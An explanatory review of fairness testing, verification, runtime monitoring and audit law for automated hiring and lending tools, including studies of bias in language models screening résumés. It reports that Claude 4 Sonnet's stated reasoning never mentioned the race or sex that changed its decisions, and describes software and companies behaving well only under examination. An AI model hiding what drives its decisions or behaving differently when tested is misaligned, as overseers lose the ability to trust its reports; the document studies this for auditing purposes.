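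For an energy shield, the approval probability determines where the average settles. A steep energy function can limit the effect of an error in the assumed probability. With the exponential shield above, designed for a probability of 0.7, the average settles at about 0.51 if the true probability is 0.8. If the probability is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it from the procedure's original decisions, and Cano and colleagues prove that the average still converges to the target.

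Retraining removes that guarantee because it can change the approval probability at any time. The 2025 survey reported no known work on enforcing fairness in changing systems, but the energy-shield paper now offers a partial solution. Even if the probability changes arbitrarily, the average eventually stays within a band whose width depends on how steep the energy function is. For the weak shield in the worked example, that band runs from about 0.23 to 0.77.

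## What offline tests, proofs and audits establish

Monitors and shields work on decisions about real people. A developer can also check a program before anyone applies, and an outsider can examine it later from its records. In each case, the conclusion depends on what the person doing the checking has to supply:

| Check | What it takes as given | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | A program that runs, and inputs that the tester chooses | How the program treats those inputs, or the population they represent |
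| Static verification | The program's text and a model of the population | Whether the definition holds for that population |
| Audit | Past decisions or test data that a company hands over | How each group fared in those data |

### Changing only the protected attribute

FairTest, an early testing tool, measured statistical links between a program's results and a protected attribute, but people had to write its tests by hand. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, which generates tests from a schema that lists the fields in a record and the values each field can take.

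Themis computes two scores. The group discrimination score is the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates among the groups. The causal discrimination score is the share of records for which changing only the protected attribute changes the decision. With *f* as the decision procedure and *x* as a random record, it is:

$$\Pr\big(f(x') \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x' \text{ that differs from } x \text{ only in the protected attribute}\big)$$

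Suppose a lender approves only women who own their homes and men who rent. If half of each sex own their homes, both selection rates are 50% and the group score is zero. But changing the sex on any application reverses the decision, so the causal score is 100%.

Running the program on every possible record would take too long, so Themis draws records at random, with every value of a field equally likely. If the decision changed for a share *p* of the first *r* records, the margin of error is:

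$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

Here *z* is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. Themis stops once the margin is below a limit that the tester sets. For a limit of five percentage points, it needs at most about 660 records, plus the altered copies of each.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) objects that these statistics are only approximate and that Themis does not correct for running many tests. The published scores contain some noise. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the exact causal score cannot be lower than the group score, yet they report a causal score of 7.2% and a group score of 8.9% for one classifier. A difference of one or two percentage points between scores therefore means little.

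Themis can also search for every combination of fields that the program discriminates on. With 20 fields there are more than a million combinations, but Themis can skip most of them. If changing race alone alters 80% of decisions, then allowing both race and age to change must alter at least 80%, because age can stay the same. So once a combination exceeds the tester's threshold, Themis skips every larger combination that contains it. This pruning cut the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for group scores and 148 for causal scores. A few extreme cases raise those averages (the geometric means are 151 and 26), and for some classifiers pruning saved less than a fifth of the tests.

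Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 classifiers, 12 of which came from methods meant to prevent discrimination. One was a decision tree that predicted income from census data, and whose training method was supposed to stop it discriminating by sex:

| Attribute changed | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |

The training had almost equalised the rates for men and women, but changing only the sex still altered one decision in nine. Changing only the race altered 38.4% of decisions. When the same method was used to avoid racial discrimination instead, the causal score for race was only 1.78%. A developer who trains a model to be fair on one attribute therefore needs to test the others too.

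However, the 38.4% is a share of invented records. Themis picks every value with equal probability, so it generates 17-year-olds with doctorates as often as 40-year-olds with doctorates. The share of real applicants whose decision depends on their race could be much higher or lower. Themis can also compute its scores on a realistic set of records supplied by the tester, but without a confidence level. The 2017 experiments did not try this.

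Random records can also hide a group difference completely. Suppose the invented lender's procedure reads an applicant's income but not their sex. Its causal score for sex is zero, because changing a field it never reads cannot alter the decision. Its group score is also zero apart from sampling error, because the generated women have the same incomes on average as the generated men. Among the real applicants, however, women's approval rate is 0.71 times men's.

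### Test generators since Themis

Most later tools search for discriminatory pairs instead of estimating how common they are. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the usual method. The generator takes two records that differ only in the protected attribute and changes their other fields, guided by a score, to find as many distinct pairs as possible that receive different decisions.

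Some generators only run the model, while others also use its internal workings. A neural network's gradients show how its output would respond to a small change in each field, so a generator can use them to find where the decision is about to flip. *FairLint-DL* (2026) builds on this second approach and displays the pairs in the code editor so that developers can deal with them early. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) explores the paths a calculation can take through a network. It found discriminatory pairs even in models that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias, but it does not yet scale to large networks.

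Changing one field can produce a record that makes no sense, such as a man whose listed relationship is "wife". For handwritten programs, *Fairness Invariants* (2026) therefore also updates the fields that depend on the protected attribute. For neural networks, it still uses Themis to find the pairs, then tries to explain and correct the discrimination.

These pairs are useful for debugging, since each is a specific case the developer can reproduce, but they are a poor measure of how unfair a model is. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that such tools typically report that discriminatory cases exist without measuring the significance of differences between groups. If a search finds 5,000 pairs in one model and 500 in another, the first model may discriminate more, or the search may have worked better on that model.

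Tests for language models apply the same idea to text. Metamorphic testing checks how the answers to two related prompts compare, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. For example, if two prompts differ only in the applicant's ethnicity, the recommendation should be the same. *GenFair* (2025) generates such prompts for gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. On GPT-4.0 and LLaMA-3.0, both now old models, it detected faults at a higher rate than earlier methods and produced more varied tests. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists several similar tools, including Meta-Fair.

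A language model's randomness complicates these tests. Suppose a model recommends a certain CV 70% of the time, whatever name is on it. If the tester runs it once with each of two names, the answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, even though the name has no effect. The tester should instead run the CV many times with each name and compare the shares of positive answers.

### A proof and the population it assumes

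Static verification, unlike testing, also covers records that nobody has tried. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) treats a fairness definition as a property to prove about a program, given a population model with a probability for each kind of applicant.

The following hiring program, adapted from an example by Bastani and colleagues, shows how much the population model matters:

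```
def offer_job(college_rank, years):
    if college_rank <= 5: return True
    return years > 5
```

It offers a job to anyone from a top-five college and to anyone with more than five years' experience. It never reads the applicant's sex. In the population model, college rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 for both sexes. Years of experience also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of 15 for men and 10 for women. An applicant is refused only if both tests fail, so the share of women who get an offer is:

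$$1 - \Pr(\text{rank} > 5)\cdot\Pr(\text{years} \leq 5) = 1 - 0.977 \times 0.159 \approx 0.845$$

The same calculation gives 0.978 for men. The table shows what happens if only the women's average experience changes:

| Women's average experience | Women offered a job | Men offered a job | Ratio | 0.8 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 97.8% | 97.8% | 1.00 | Holds |
| 10 years | 84.5% | 97.8% | 0.86 | Holds |
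| 8 years | 73.2% | 97.8% | 0.75 | Fails |

Each row is a valid proof about the same three lines of code. The verdict changes when women's average experience drops below about 8.8 years, which could happen if the employer started advertising to recent graduates.

Real classifiers rarely allow such a short calculation. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool for handling them. It represents each applicant as a point on a chart with one axis per field, and the applicants the program accepts form a region. The selection rate is the probability that an applicant falls inside that region.

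FairSquare fills the region with rectangular boxes, because the probability of a box is easy to compute. The boxes' total probability is a lower limit on the probability of the region. Filling the space outside the region in the same way gives an upper limit. As FairSquare adds boxes, the limits move closer together, and it stops when the possible values of the ratio are all on one side of the required threshold. Anyone can verify the result independently by checking the boxes.

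The researchers tested FairSquare on 39 problems, which combined 13 small programs with three population models and required a ratio above 0.85. It solved 32, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. None of the decision trees read the person's sex, but several were unfair under the two models that included correlations between fields. Under the model with no correlations, every program FairSquare could settle was fair, for the same reason that Themis's random records would hide the lender's gap. In one unfair tree, the researchers added a 15% chance of overturning a low-salary decision for a woman. The tree then passed under all three models, but its accuracy fell from 79% to 76%.

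FairSquare exceeded the time limit on the remaining seven problems. These included a neural network with three inputs and only two hidden units, which it could not settle under any of the population models. Boxes approximate slanted boundaries poorly, and such boundaries arise when a program adds several fields together, as neural networks do.

The 2016 paper suggests that a government agency could publish an official population model, based for instance on census data, and that organisations would have to verify their programs against it. This would stop a company from choosing a model that makes its program look fair. But a lender or employer decides only about people who apply, and they may differ from the residents a census describes.

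### Larger models and sampled guarantees

Bastani and colleagues' tool, VeriFair, uses sampling instead of boxes. It draws artificial people from the population model, runs the program on them and estimates the selection rates. Like the uniformly sound monitors described earlier, it uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often it checks them. It stops when the intervals are narrow enough to decide whether the program meets the fairness definition. Since VeriFair never reads the program's text, it is closer to a very large offline test than to a proof in the strict sense. However, the tester can make the chance of a wrong answer extremely small, and the researchers chose one in ten billion.

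Researchers ran VeriFair on a network with about 16 million parameters that recognised drawings of dogs. The fairness definition required the network to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at least 0.85 times as often as dogs drawn inside it. VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 generated drawings to find a violation. The ratio was about 0.59, far below the limit. When the researchers moved the limit to 0.60, the run took 84 hours, even with a less demanding error probability of one in 100,000. With the limit at 0.59, it had not finished after 96 hours.

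VeriFair's running time depends on how long the model takes to make one decision and how close the model is to the limit, not directly on its number of parameters. A language model that takes one second per decision would need about eight hours to make 28,000 decisions. Model size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to checking group definitions, provided that the tester accepts a sampled guarantee.

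The error probability of one in ten billion covers only bad luck in drawing artificial people from the population model, so the result could still be wrong if those people differ from the real applicants. Bastani and colleagues note that their tool can run on real people as they arrive if no population model is available, which would make it a runtime monitor.

Other researchers have reduced the size of the verification problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) samples a network's behaviour to build a simpler Markov chain that approximates the network, then checks the chain. If the check fails, the method identifies the neurons responsible and adjusts them. *Fairify* (2022) verifies individual fairness by dividing the possible inputs into parts and removing neurons that cannot affect the result within each part. It can also return a pair of records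 that violates the definition.

Individual fairness can be defined as requiring the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute. Proving this requires no population model. The proof covers every record in the stated range, so it stays valid when different people apply. But it doesn't limit the gap between groups, and any procedure that never reads the protected attribute satisfies the definition. The three-line hiring program would pass even with a ratio of 0.75.

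*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds on these methods by training a network in a way that certifies its individual fairness. *Lumos* (2025) extends certification to language models and covers counterfactual bias, among other properties.

### New York City's yearly audit

Developers usually carry out tests and proofs themselves. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

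The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's rules include a worked example about a tool that screens CVs. These are three of its results:

| Group | Selected | Rate | Compared with | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
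| Women | 555 of 1,181 | 47% | Men | 0.98 |
| Black applicants | 170 of 390 | 44% | White applicants | 0.84 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41% | White men | 0.79 |

The last ratio depends heavily on chance. It would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more Native American woman. The rules don't require confidence intervals, but they allow the auditor to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary gives the reason, the group's size and its selection rate.

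The example's ratios also exclude 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, though the summary has to state how many people are missing. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to just under 0.8.

Many hiring tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women's interview rate is still only a quarter of men's.

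The audit must normally use historical data from real use of the tool. The data may come from several employers, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' records. Test data are allowed only when historical data are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rules do not define. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

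Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that this law places no obligation on an employer when an audit finds a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply. The fines are for using a tool without a valid audit or failing to give notice. They are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation.

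### What reviewers found in New York

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for race or combinations of race and sex.

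In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, more applicants had missing data than complete data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

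Of the audit reports, 16% used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, and such scores cannot be used to assess the tool. When employers pooled their data, readers often could not tell how much came from the company that published the audit. A company with a strict cut-off score could therefore publish reassuring results based mostly on data from companies with lenient cut-offs.

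The published audits are also unlikely to be typical. Employers decide for themselves whether their software counts as an automated decision tool under the law. A tool counts only if it replaces human judgement, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that when an employer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt. A search of 267 employers, described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, since publishing one could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

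*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that New York City's Local Law 144 failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas the city's own review had found one. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department responsible has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

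The law's main achievement so far is making public some selection rates that few employers would have published voluntarily. The figures may be out of date when a candidate reads them, because the rules don't require a new audit when the vendor retrains the tool during the year.

### Testing and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires checks on high-risk systems both before release and during use. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market, against measures and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. Article 10 requires the provider to examine the training, validation and test data for possible bias. After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also monitor how it operates.

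The Act does not require any particular fairness measure. A provider could test for equal opportunity before release and then monitor only overall accuracy, unless regulators or technical standards require more. New York's law, by contrast, prescribes a formula but does not require monitoring between audits.

The EU has postponed these duties. The new date for hiring and credit scoring is 2 December 2027, as noted above, and Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk under the rules in section 1, so the monitoring duty appears to start on the same dates.

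Providers of hiring and credit systems also carry out the required conformity assessment themselves, so no independent auditor has to see the test results before release.

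## Runtime checking and offline testing compared

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky argue for runtime checking because test data may not represent the people the program will decide about. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The people in the test data may differ from the people the program meets in use.
2. If they differ, a program that passed its test may violate the same definition in use.
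3. Live decisions concern the right people.
4. Enough decisions about the right people will reveal a violation.
5. A developer who wants to know whether a program is fair in use should therefore monitor its live decisions.

Test data can differ from real applicants' data, and the evidence is mixed on whether this difference changes the result of a fairness check.

### Measured changes between test and use

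In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used American census surveys to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in the others, the gap between racial groups grew in some states and shrank in others. A model corrected to satisfy demographic parity in its training state could violate it in another. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses the same kind of data to test models trained in California on 11 other states. Two standard corrections for unequal error rates missed their fairness target in all 11.

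Time mattered much less in the census data. Ding and colleagues trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the racial gap hardly moved, and a model corrected for demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. This is evidence against the idea that fairness tests quickly go out of date. However, a country's population changes slowly, while one advertising campaign can change who applies to an employer.

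Fairness did change in a longer study of hospital patients. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter up to 2023 on about 1.57 million further operations. The difference in accuracy between women and men grew in all three models. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. The readmission model became less accurate overall, but its racial gaps stayed stable.

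The direction of change depended on the measure. In the pneumonia model, accuracy became less equal between women and men, while calibration (how closely the predicted risks match what happens) became more equal. A hospital that monitored only one of these measures could have concluded that the model was becoming fairer or less fair, depending on which one it chose. Updates had mixed effects. Recalibrating the readmission model six times brought the accuracy gap between the sexes back to about its original size. Four updates to the pneumonia model had no clear effect on its accuracy gap, and they reversed the trend toward equal calibration because they helped men more than women.

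Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they did not correct for the many comparisons they made. They also measured trends without setting a fairness limit, so the study doesn't show how often a test that passed would later have failed.

Some disagreement between measures follows from arithmetic. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when outcome rates change within groups, some fairness definitions carry over exactly and others can drift, even if the classifier stays the same. Demographic parity can drift because a group's selection rate depends on the share *p* of its members who would repay:

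$$\text{selection rate} = \text{true positive rate} \times p + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-p)$$

The invented lender approves 80% of women who would repay and 20% of those who would default. If a recession lowers *p* for women from 50% to 40%, their approval rate falls from 50% to 44%, and the ratio to men's rate falls from 0.71 to 0.63. True positive rates stay at 80% for both sexes, so equal opportunity still holds. This assumes that applications from women who would repay look the same as before, which may not be true in a recession.

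Changing a language model's prompt can change the result of a fairness test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the differences in interview rates were close to zero. When they kept the instruction but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants. Across the models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

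The effect was hard to predict. Adding Meta's company description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading models of the time when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the explanations would not have helped, because in 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, its reasoning never mentioned either.

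These results support the premise that a system that passes a fairness test may still be unfair in use, but they also weaken the case for monitoring, because Karvonen and Marks found the gaps with an offline test. A developer who tested the real prompt could have found them before launch.

### Testing for populations that have not arrived yet

A developer can also test a program on populations that differ from the stored one, as the earlier proofs about the three-line hiring program did by varying women's average experience. With men's approval rate at 70%, the invented lender meets the 0.8 rule only if at least 40% of its female applicants are higher earners. The developer could have calculated that threshold before launch.

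*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) generalises this idea. Instead of the gap in the test data alone, the method computes the largest gap in any population *Q* within a chosen distance δ of the test data:

$$\max_{Q:\ \text{distance}(Q,\ \text{test data}) \leq \delta} \text{gap}(Q)$$

In an experiment with home-loan data, the researchers drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier and computed this worst case, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The worst case was usually larger than the gap in the full data set, as a safe estimate should be. But each sample came from that data set, so the experiment tested protection against unlucky samples more than against a new kind of applicant. The developer also has to choose δ, and real applicants can differ from the test data by more than δ.

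### How far live decisions settle the question

Live decisions concern the people the program is used on, which is an advantage over any test file. But they leave out people who never applied, and they lack the outcomes that some definitions require, as earlier sections explained. Pooling decisions can also hide a violation. A software vendor that combines all its customers' decisions will soon have plenty of data, but if one employer's applicants face a gap of 0.2 in men's favour and an equally large employer's face the same gap in women's favour, the pooled gap is zero. Ding and colleagues found that applying a correction nationally gave different results from applying one state by state, so a developer has to decide which population the definition is about.

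Enough decisions will reveal a violation if the program and its applicants stay the same and the monitor receives the data it needs. This may take thousands of decisions, even for a large gap between large groups, and a small employer may never make that many. Baumeister and colleagues accept that monitoring cannot prevent every unfair decision and aim to reduce the number by alerting people early. In the COMPAS replay, even an early alarm depended on outcomes that took two years to observe.

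The argument therefore gives a good reason to monitor, but not a reason to stop testing.

### What a test can do before launch

The simplest advantage of an offline test is that nobody loses a job or a loan while it runs. A tester can also change only the name on an application to separate the effect of the applicant's sex from that of work history or choice of job. Selection rates monitored at runtime combine these effects.

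This kind of pairing is also very precise. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications each, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both versions the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of the rest and the Black name in 443, so the gap was:

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

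The 95% confidence interval extended about 0.3 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Pairing allows this precision because most differences between applicants cancel out. If a company selects about half of its applicants, a comparison of real selection rates would need more than 200,000 people from each group to be equally precise.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. A developer therefore can't assume that one model version's result applies to the next, but repeating the test takes only computing time.

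A test can also generate as many members of a small group as it needs. Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants. After 10,000 live decisions, only 200 concern that group. With Hoeffding's inequality and 95% confidence, the margin of error for its selection rate is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 200}} \approx 0.10$$

If the program has selected 35% of this group and 50% of everyone else, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the program may or may not satisfy the 0.8 rule. This range assumes a single planned check, with a margin of error of 0.10 on the group's selection rate. Cano and colleagues' formula for checking after every decision doubles that margin to 0.20.

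A tester can generate 10,000 members of the group and reduce the margin to 0.014, while a monitor would need half a million live decisions to match that. *HALF* (2025) uses this approach on a smaller scale. It starts with 500 pairs of jobs and candidates and makes seven versions of each résumé, one neutral and one for each combination of two sexes and three ethnicities. Every combination therefore gets 500 applications, however rare it is among real applicants.

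Even very large organisations have this problem with live data. Davis and colleagues had to limit their comparison to Black and white patients. Their data included 11,396 operations on Native American patients over the ten years, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall pneumonia rate, that would be about seven cases a quarter.

An estimate from a population model may be wrong if the generated applicants differ from real ones, however many the tester generates. Changing the name on real applications avoids much of this problem, but it measures the effect of the name rather than the group's selection rate.

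A badly designed test can also show a gap that would not arise in use. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare pairs of résumés that differed in cues to ethnic background. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the ratio of selection rates relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below 0.8. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, which is right for an employer that scores each applicant separately. An employer whose software always forces a choice might see a similar gap in practice, so the test should match how the company uses the model.

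### Who chooses the measure and who hears the alarm

A company usually controls both its tests and its monitors. In Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's design, the developer chooses the fairness definition, the threshold and the confidence level, and receives the alert. So runtime checking by itself does not make a company accountable to anyone else.

The result of a fairness test can depend on which output it measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five language models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills. Each model estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1% to 2.8%. The recommended jobs differed only slightly in how managerial they were. The written assessments described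 women as warmer and less assertive. A developer could make a model look fairer by testing the job recommendations and leaving out the salaries.

The result also depends on what the tester changes between versions. Keita and colleagues changed descriptive words as well as names and pronouns, so a woman might be "empathetic" where a man was "decisive". In a separate experiment on 300 résumés, they changed only the name, title and pronouns. This raised men's salaries in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Gao and colleagues, who tested decisions about whom to call, found that most models released since 2024 slightly favoured women. Both results could be correct, since they concern different decisions and different cues.

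The choice of test data also matters. More than 300 fairness papers have used Adult, a data set from a 1994 census survey in which the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Ding and colleagues found that a standard model was 85% accurate overall but 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women. The higher figures reflect how few people in these groups earned that much in 1994. A program that answered "no" for everyone would have been right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

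Companies' own statements about fairness are not reliable. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that hiring vendors often cannot substantiate their claims to have reduced bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) adds that these claims often don't match any technically defensible definition of fairness. The underlying research dates from 2020 and may not describe today's vendors, but vendors still have the same incentive to publish flattering measures.

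An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Linguistic Triggers* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of a simulated AI whose recommendations were racially biased. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employer therefore can't count on recruiters to notice a biased program unaided.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes separate roles for staff overseeing a system that evaluates video interviews. Some check individual applicants for factors that could distort the evaluation, such as an accent or poor sound. Others watch for changes in how the system rates different groups. Both report to compliance staff, who decide whether a problem concerns fairness. This division is sensible, but staff who report to the company's managers may still face pressure to keep a profitable system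 running.

Outsiders can sometimes do the monitoring instead, as with the EU's database of moderation decisions, although the platforms still supply the records. Baumeister and colleagues hope that such monitoring will let regulators act on problems as they arise, without waiting for an investigation.

### Behaving well only under examination

For more than ten years, car makers sold millions of diesel cars with software that cleaned the exhaust properly only in official tests. Biewer, Baum and colleagues explain in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) that this was easy because regulators used a single test with a fixed speed for each of its 1,180 seconds, so the software only had to detect that pattern.

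Their remedy is to test conditions close to the official ones. They let the speed vary by up to 15 km/h and had an algorithm search for the worst case. For one Audi from 2020, the predicted emissions rose from 86 to 182 milligrams per kilometre. (They used a statistical model of the car's emissions and left a test with the real car for later.)

A company could use similar tricks in a fairness audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several, including showing the auditor a biased sample and answering the auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones. Auditors can respond by comparing the answers with an independent source, hiding their test cases among many others, or requiring a cryptographic proof. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a company can also change its model after the audit. Both papers describe what a dishonest company could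 do, so they are weaker evidence of actual cheating than the diesel scandal.

Runtime checking makes some of these tricks harder. If the monitor covers every decision, there is no separate test for the program to detect, and a model changed after the audit is still checked. But a company that controls the monitor can leave out inconvenient records or switch it off. An outside auditor could check for missing records by comparing the number of monitored decisions with the number of applicants who received an answer.

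### Monitors that also probe the program

Biewer and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their monitor takes each real applicant as they arrive and searches for an invented applicant whom the program treats too differently. Let *P* be the program, *x* a real applicant and *x*′ an invented one. The program is fair to *x* if, for every possible *x*′:

$$d_{\text{out}}(P(x), P(x')) \leq f(d_{\text{in}}(x, x'))$$

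Here *d*ᵢₙ measures how different two applicants are, *d*ₒᵤₜ measures how different their results are, and *f* sets the largest acceptable difference in results for a given difference between applicants. The fairness score for a pair is this limit minus the actual difference in results, so a negative score means a violation.

The search starts with the real applicant's record and makes small changes to it. If a change lowers the fairness score, the search continues from the new record. Sometimes it also continues from a record with a higher score, which helps it avoid getting stuck. When time runs out, the monitor reports the lowest score it found, divided by the acceptable difference. For example, if *f* allows a difference of 5 points and the program gives the real applicant 52 and the invented one 67, the difference of 15 points is three times the limit, and the reported score is (5 −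 15) / 5, or −2.

The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary university that scores 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme. The monitor flags three of them. One is Alexa, whose low score would lead to rejection. An invented applicant who differs from her only in having attended the university ranked just below hers receives a much higher score. The employee who checks the case finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, and suspects racial discrimination. Another flagged applicant had received too high a score, and the employee rejects him after looking at his record.

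This method can help even the first applicant, before the decision takes effect, and it doesn't require data on anyone's group. However, someone has to choose the two distance measures and *f*, a choice that Biewer and colleagues describe as an open research problem. The invented applicants may be implausible, so a person has to review each alarm. The search can also miss a violation in the time available. Like other checks of individual fairness, this one doesn't limit the gap between groups.

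The method would be slow and less reliable for language models. If each applicant were checked against 1,000 invented ones and each answer took one second, checking all 4,096 applicants one after another would take about 47 days. Random variation in the model's answers could also be mistaken for unfairness.

A simpler combination would suit language models better. The company could rerun a random tenth of its real applications with a different name, without acting on the second answer. This would produce matched pairs from its real applicants and its actual prompt. The check would also be harder to cheat, because the altered applications arrive along with the ordinary ones.

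### One hiring system under both kinds of check

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen 1,000 CVs a month, half of them from women, and requires women's selection rate to be at least 0.8 times men's. The model selects 50% of applicants without a career break and 10% of those with one, regardless of sex.

Before launch, the developer runs 5,000 stored CVs through the real prompt, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The names make no difference to the model's selections. In the stored CVs, 20% of the women and 10% of the men have had a career break, so the model selects 42% of women and 46% of men. The ratio of the two rates is 0.91, and the model passes.

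The company then advertises to people returning to work, and 60% of the women who apply have had a career break. The model now selects 26% of women and still selects 46% of men, a ratio of 0.57. An interval monitor that checks after every decision would take about 5,500 decisions, or five and a half months, to establish the violation. By then the model would have refused about 300 more women than a model that only just met the 0.8 rule. A betting test with a well-chosen stake would need about 400 decisions, or less than two weeks.

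The developer could also have calculated before launch that the model would fail once more than 33% of female applicants had career breaks. The company could then monitor that share and establish that it was above 33% after about 110 women had applied, which would take about a week. But this works only if the developer thinks of career breaks in advance and the model keeps treating them the same way. Monitoring the selection rates requires neither.

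Later, the supplier replaces the model with one that favours men's names by 3 percentage points. The developer can repeat the name test in an afternoon and find the change. A monitor with Hoeffding margins would need about 19,500 decisions, collected over more than a year and a half, to establish a gap of that size in a single planned check.

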